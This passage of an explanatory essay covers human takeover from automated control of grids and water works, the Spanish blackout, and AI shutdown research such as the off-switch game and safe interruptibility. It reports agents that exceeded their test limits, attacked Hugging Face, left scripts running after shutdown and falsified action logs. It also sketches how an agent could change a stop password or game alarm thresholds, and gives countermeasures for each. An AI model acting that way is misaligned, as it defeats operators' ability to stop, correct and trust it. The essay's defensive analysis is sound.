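Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and caused the next to disconnect. On the previous occasion, the operators had taken about four minutes to connect the first reactor after the voltage began to rise. This time they had 57 seconds before the first large loss. In that time the voltage at one substation rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts, still below the Spanish limit of 435, so an operator waiting for it to cross the limit would not have acted. ENTSO-E found that about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32 and that the operators couldn't connect the rest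 in time. According to pv magazine's report on the panel's findings, they also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the generators were supplying.

Automatic defences responded as designed. A response fixed in advance is quick enough, but it can still be wrong for the problem. The frequency fell from 49 to 48 Hz in 1.44 seconds, slightly faster than on the invented grid, and equipment cut off customers in six steps as it fell. But engineers had designed those cuts for a shortage of power. Bialek points out that disconnecting customers also reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more plants dropped out.

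Heavier spinning machines, which give a grid more inertia, would not have prevented the blackout either. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that in the panel's simulations, Spain still fell out of sync with the European grid even with more inertia. Larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

People disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2026), which operates the Spanish grid, maintains that it did not fail and that it followed the rules before, during and after the blackout. The panel found causes in the grid operator's practices, the generating companies and the regulations, and ENTSO-E states that the report doesn't assign liability. In April 2026 Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies, according to Bialek.

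Manual switching was too slow in this failure, and the panel recommends automating it. Loss of practice doesn't explain the failure well, since the operators had been switching lines and reactors all morning and nothing suggests that they had forgotten how. The case is a problem for people who want to keep tasks in human hands so that staff stay skilled, because some tasks have to be done faster than even a skilled person can do them.

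The operators had more time to decide the evening before the blackout. One of the plants due to control the voltage in the south-west broke down on 27 April, and at 8:36 p.m. they scheduled a substitute for only a few hours of the night and morning. When they looked for another plant during the second set of swings, the fastest needed an hour and a half to connect. They had had 16 hours to consider keeping one more plant running through midday, though this might not have prevented the blackout, which had many causes.

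### What experiments have measured

Neither case involved an AI program, and there is little evidence on people taking over from AI in real control rooms. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe AI decision support in the control rooms of high-voltage grids as still at an early stage. The GridOptions tool leaves all control with the operators, so they never have to take it back. At Yokkaichi, the 35-day run ended without a manual takeover, so it provides no data on how long one would take.

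Laboratory studies simulate control-room work more closely than they simulate taking over from an AI. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI panel that named the cause of a coming failure before the alarm sounded and summarised the steps to take, while the other group worked through the procedures without it. An experiment like this can test whether advice helps people who are already in charge, but not how well they would manage after an AI had operated the valves for a month.

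In a narrower study using a nuclear simulator, *ATIM* (2026) recorded participants' mouse movements and response times as they read a printed procedure and checked values on a digital control panel, to predict how long such actions take. A model like this could estimate the "act" part of the time budget and some of the "notice" part. But the participants were given a procedure, so they had to do little of the work of understanding the situation.

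*InSight-R* (2025) shows how small these studies can be. Six graduate students in nuclear science each carried out five tasks of four to seven steps on a reactor simulator, with a reward for the fastest. They used a card that made them verify each step, and none of them skipped one. That amounts to at most 210 steps. Even if people skipped 1.4 per cent of steps, and each step were independent, 210 steps would contain no omissions about one time in 20. Students who have just finished their training also differ from night-shift operators who haven't run the plant by hand for months.

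*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) measured how drivers steered a full-size car in a wrap-around simulator during the first seconds after the automation returned control. It focused on those seconds because the driver's state of mind is changing quickly and the risk is higher. Control-room staff may well go through a similar phase. But drivers can see the road, while operators have to work out the state of a plant from numbers, so takeover times measured in one setting should not be applied to the other.

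A plant can measure how quickly its own staff take over. Suppose a water works has a process that allows 15 minutes for a takeover. It runs ten unannounced trials and times the staff from the alarm to the right action. Nine trials succeed, in just over eight minutes on average, but the tenth takes 24 because the operator first chases a false explanation. The works should plan for that failure, even though the average of all ten trials is about ten minutes.

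### Holding actions and staged handover

The most dependable remedy is to give people more time by having simple equipment hold the process in a tolerable condition until somebody understands what is happening. In the tank example, the PLC could slow the main pumps from 120 litres a second to 45 once the tank has room for only 60 cubic metres more. The town still draws 20 litres a second, so the tank gains 25 litres a second and takes 40 minutes to fill instead of ten.

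Stopping the pumps altogether would leave the town without water if the level reading were false and the tank were really almost empty. At 45 litres a second, the pumps supply more than the town uses at night and the tank fills slowly, so running them at that rate does little harm whichever explanation is true, which is a good test for any holding action. It stops being safe when people get up and turn on their showers, so the PLC should keep sounding an alarm until someone takes responsibility.

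Spain's experience supports holding actions but also shows how they can go wrong. The panel wants automatic control of the shunt reactors, and grid defences that respond to a fast rise in voltage as well as to a fall in frequency. Enlit reports that the panel also asked grid companies to choose suitable alarm settings for rapid changes in voltage. Such an alarm could have sounded early in the minute after 12:32:00, when the voltage was still normal but climbing. Automatic reactors could have used the extra seconds, though it is doubtful that a person could have.

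A staged handover returns control in several steps. On flight 447, the pilots were given control of the whole aircraft at once, without warning, along with a list of faults. At the water works, the AI could alert the operator when its readings start to disagree, before it reaches the limit at which it has to hand over control. Conventional control would then take over the pumps and the chlorine while she reads a short summary of what changed and what the AI last did. She could switch the dosing pump to manual first and leave the main pumps on automatic until the chlorine was steady.

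The evidence for handing over control in stages is mostly indirect. It comes from Bainbridge's point that operators need time to build a picture of the system's state, and from driving research that treats the moments after a handover as a risk in their own right. The obvious danger is that the operator doesn't respond, so the conventional control must be able to carry on without her. She must also always be able to skip the stages and press the red button.

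### Manual running and drills

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that wasn't practical. The CISA guide also warns that staff can lose skills by relying on AI. At the water works, the rehearsal days already in the budget could include an hour in which each employee doses chlorine by hand from laboratory tests, with the tank full, a colleague watching and the safety system on. Nobody has shown how often operators need to practise. If the stopwatch times get worse from one quarter to the next, an hour a quarter is too little.

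Running the system manually in normal conditions maintains manual skills but gives no practice in diagnosing faults, which is where the crew of flight 447 failed. Drills need to provide that practice. The trainer should leave the fault unnamed, add a misleading alarm or two, and sometimes stage a fault for which the right response is to leave the automation alone, so that staff don't learn to override it every time.

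Drills may be most useful for the slow work of restoring power after a collapse. Spain took until about four the next morning to restore its transmission grid, and Portugal until shortly after midnight. Operators had to restart power stations without help from the grid, called a black start, then build up small islands of supply and join them together. Power Magazine reports that attempts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other regions, and that some of the units meant for black starts were hard to start. It also reports that distribution companies and generators lost voice communications.

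The panel recommends realistic black-start tests, and joint training for grid companies, distributors and power stations, at least every three years. It also recommends voice links that work for 24 hours without the public telephone network. The panel has no power to enforce these recommendations. Three years is a long gap for a skill that Bainbridge thought people should practise every shift. An operator who changes jobs every four years might take part in one exercise, and the next real restart could be handled by a crew that has never done one together.

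## Would an AI system obstruct an order to stop?

An AI may carry on even after an operator notices a fault in time, understands it and gives the right order. The cause would usually be an ordinary fault or a lock-out, but a capable AI agent might also carry on because stopping would prevent it from finishing its task. This matters even for an AI that only declines unlawful orders, since such an AI is safe only if it gives up control when a person takes it.

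### Why stopping can count against the task

Suppose the water works replaced its setpoint program with a general AI agent, which takes instructions in ordinary language, makes plans and uses computers. The manager tells it to cut the month's electricity bill as far as possible. If it runs all month, it saves $2,500. If the operator switches it off after ten days, it saves about $830. A plan that includes changing the password on her stop command therefore scores higher than one that doesn't, unless the agent's instructions or training discourage this.

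An agent could obstruct an order to stop because staying on is useful for almost any task. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The agent doesn't need to fear death or dislike the operator.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this reasoning proves less than people often think. An agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. Staying on could serve the electricity goal and still be worse than shutting down when all the agent's goals are counted. That depends on what the goals are and how much each one counts, which the reasoning doesn't specify.

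He criticizes the claim that people couldn't shut down an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, and he is probably right that this claim needs more evidence. But a town would want to know about an agent that obstructed even one stop order in a hundred, even if the worst result was a week of bad water.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In their model, a robot has thought of an action but isn't sure how much the action is worth to a person, while being off is worth 0. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

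Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. Acting alone yields, on average,

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

If the robot waits, and the person blocks the action only when it is bad, the result is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better by 4.5, the average loss that her veto prevents. A robot designed to serve her interests therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, even though it estimates that the action is more likely to be good than bad.

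People make mistakes, however. If she errs at rate *e* in both cases, she blocks a good action with probability *e* and allows a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting then yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 15 × *e* = 7 − 11.5*e*

Waiting beats acting alone only while *e* is below about 0.39. At 0.5, her decision is no better than a coin toss, and waiting yields 1.25, half what the robot would get by acting alone. The benefit of waiting comes entirely from her judgement, so a robot in this model has no incentive to allow a switch that goes off at random.

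The model is based on a more forgiving assumption, that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot has, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### When the robot is too sure, or sure of the wrong thing

The result weakens as the robot becomes more confident. The payoffs in this table are still +10 and −15.

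| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Acting alone | Waiting for a perfect person | Waiting is better while her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

A robot that is certain of the right action gains nothing by deferring to a person who never makes mistakes, and loses by deferring to anyone else. Sometimes it is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But in their model the robot's choice depends on its own estimate of the person's error rate, so the robot itself judges who is too unreliable to obey. An operator who stops the AI whenever she is uneasy will often stop it needlessly, and a program that counted each of those stops as a mistake would have less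 and less reason to defer to her.

Confidence also does more harm when the goal is wrong. Suppose the engineers define the town's values only by electricity and average chlorine, and forget the houses at the far end of the pipes. The program proposes a low dose and calculates a 99 per cent chance that it is worth +10, when its true value to the town is −15. When the operator blocks the dose, the program treats this as her mistake, because the engineers didn't program in the possibility that its goal is missing something. If it then puts her error rate above 1.5 per cent, it calculates that bypassing her is the better choice.

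The off-switch game helps only if the engineers make the program uncertain about the thing they got wrong. They can do that for mistakes they suspect, such as an error in the price of electricity at night, but not easily for mistakes that never occurred to them, which are the ones where the town would most need the switch.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, approached the problem from the designer's side. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the incentives to resist that a rational agent would have by default. Thorstad lists the four conditions they set. The system must:

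- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

An obvious approach is to reward the system for stopping. Suppose the agent at the water works has an expected score of 100 points for finishing its task. If stopping earns it 50, it scores higher by blocking the stop button. If stopping earns it 120, it scores higher by pressing the button itself or alarming the operator until she does. Only a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, and engineers would have to recalculate it whenever the agent's expected score changed. Researchers call this method utility indifference.

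An indifferent agent scores the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to block the button. But it also has no reason to repair a broken wire behind it, so it can fail the third condition. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a stricter goal, in which the AI wants to preserve the switch but does not want to stop anyone from pressing it or make them press it. In 2015, Soares and his co-authors concluded that nobody had shown that any proposal met all the conditions they thought reasonable.

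The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Thorstad questions how well this describes real agents and offers his dog as a counterexample. The dog would generally rather eat something it has found on a walk, but it drops the thing when asked because its preference changes once somebody has given an order.

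An AI could in principle work the same way, giving weight to the order itself. But its good behaviour would then depend on training, and engineers would have to test whether that training holds in new situations. Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions so far make systems noticeably worse at their work, which gives companies a reason not to use those solutions.

### Learning from interruptions

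A program can learn from experience to avoid interruptions without planning to. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied this in reinforcement learning in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They call a program safely interruptible if being interrupted doesn't teach it to prevent or seek interruptions.

Suppose a program at the water works can run the pumps fast in the evening, which earns 10 points if nobody intervenes. Half the time the operator slows them down, and the program earns 2. It can instead run them fast during her meal break, which earns only 8 because electricity costs more then, but nobody interrupts. What it learns depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next:

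Q-learning: reward + value of the *best* next action

Sarsa: reward + value of the next action *actually taken*

Sarsa includes the operator's interruptions, so it values the evening run at 6, the average of 10 and 2. It then switches to the meal break, when nobody is watching. Q-learning uses only the best continuation, so it still values the evening run at 10 and doesn't learn to avoid the operator. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that engineers can easily modify Sarsa to make it so.

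The drawback is that Q-learning tries the same evening run again the next day, because the method works by ignoring the operator's objection. If she had a good reason to object, somebody has to change the program's goal or limits.

Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* describes interruptibility as one part of corrigibility. It concerns what a program learns from being interrupted. An agent that can read the plant's manual might work out what the stop button does before anyone has pressed it, and a safe method of learning from interruptions wouldn't prevent that.

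### What AI models have done so far

In laboratory tests, some leading models continued a task after being ordered to stop. The behaviour varied widely between models, and clearer instructions removed most or all of it, so ambiguous instructions may explain much of it. The tests used models from 2025, and published replications on the stronger models of 2026 are hard to find.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not take place in a laboratory test of whether AI systems stop when told to. OpenAI had given its agents tests of computer hacking in an environment meant to be isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of the AI risk research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack. It also found that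 agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but that this very rarely held them back.

Exceeding limits is different from resisting an order to stop, and there is no evidence of such resistance. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to one of these tests and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The company began stopping the tests after an alert on 19 July. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work involving that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any agent resisting these shutdowns. The company was describing its own failure, so outside confirmation would help, but the investigators' remit ended on 13 July, before the shutdowns began.

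Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Other agents lost access the next day, when Hugging Face cancelled the credentials they had taken. One noted that it had no permissions and decided to wait.

Some agents took part in experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the other agents. One reasoned that its chance of success was already close to zero. The coffee argument explains this better than a survival instinct does, since an agent that values running only as a means to finish its task has little reason to continue once the task looks hopeless. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent with a good chance of finishing would have more reason to keep running.

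The case has two other lessons for anyone designing a stop. Agents left behind scripts meant to send information after their own runs had ended, and a few of these worked. Agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions, and did so in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. These falsifications were all apparently small tests, and seem to have been meant to fool the automatic marking rather than people. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warn that they may have missed subtler cases.

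### Rebellion, or permissions and training?

Many people who have studied the attack don't think it was a rebellion. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate it as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." OpenAI attributes the behaviour to impossible tasks, training and weak controls. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised channel came from those 198. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and had sometimes rewarded it for reaching a result in a way nobody intended. The agents also shared a credential for downloading software, which let them leave messages for one another.

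On this view, the remedy is to give agents fewer permissions and stop rewarding them for getting round obstacles. There is some evidence for this view, as OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software it uses for customers. These were the company's own early experiments, but a difference that large suggests that an agent's instructions and software matter a great deal.

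Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports the opposing view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Decoder adds that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Excess permissions explain how the agents reached Hugging Face but not why they kept going after recognising that it was out of bounds. Training may well explain that. If it does, a company that too often rewards an agent for finishing tasks despite obstacles could end up with one that obstructs a stop order and locks out its operator, even though the agent isn't rebelling.

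### The programs that run plants now

The best-documented AI programs with direct control of infrastructure are at Yokkaichi, in Google's data centres and in K-water's treatment plants. They are much narrower than these agents. Their inputs include nothing that represents being stopped, and their outputs can't change a password or send a message, so they can't form a plan to protect themselves.

General agents are different because they can read about the stop button and may have tools that affect it. The CISA and Australian guidance would largely keep them away from plant controls, but it doesn't show what each utility has connected. An agent that installs software updates on office computers might also have a password for the control network, even if nobody meant it to run the pumps.

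A narrow program can still override an operator by accident, as the setpoint program at the water works does when it overwrites her chlorine dose. It could also learn the behavior that Orseau and Armstrong studied if engineers regularly retrained it on the plant's records. If operators take over whenever an alarm sounds, and the records show low savings on those days, the retrained program may learn to keep readings just short of the alarm threshold. This looks like good control, but the alarm may not sound when the water needs attention. Engineers can leave the interrupted periods out of the training data, then ask the operators why they stepped in and adjust the limits by hand.

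### Keeping the override out of the AI's reach

None of this research gives a plant a dependable way to give an AI an incentive to allow a stop. The water works doesn't need one if the operator's red button opens the relay regardless of what the AI calculates, whether it estimates her error rate at 1 per cent or 60. The relay also doesn't affect the AI's performance, so it avoids Thorstad's objection that building shutdown behaviour into the model makes it worse at its job.

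For a narrow program, the selector switch, the relay and the limits in the PLC are probably enough. A general agent calls for a few more precautions, because it may be able to use anything its account can reach:

| What a general agent might do | What the works can do about it |
|---|---|
| Change the operator's password or the settings of the override | Keep both on equipment that the agent's account can't reach |
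| Leave a script running after it stops | Cancel its credentials at the same time, and search the machines it used |
| Report that it has stopped when it hasn't | Check the relay's position and the flow meter |
| Persuade the operator to wait | Let her stop it without a reply or an explanation |

For example, a leftover script could defeat the heartbeat timer by continuing to add one to the counter. After any stop, the PLC should therefore stay on conventional control until a person turns the switch back to AI, even if the heartbeat looks healthy. The works also has to check the services the agent is allowed to use. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection, but the agents got out through the service that supplied their software.

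If the agent is also doing harm elsewhere, its supplier can't shut it down without knowing where every copy is running. The version that OpenAI found on 29 July apparently hadn't resisted anything, but it had kept running for six days after the main shutdown.

A switch also works only if somebody decides to use it, as the advice of 27 June shows. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. The water works could similarly make the agent's permission to write setpoints expire at the end of each shift unless the operator renews it. If she forgets, or is too busy with a burst main, the plant goes back to conventional control.
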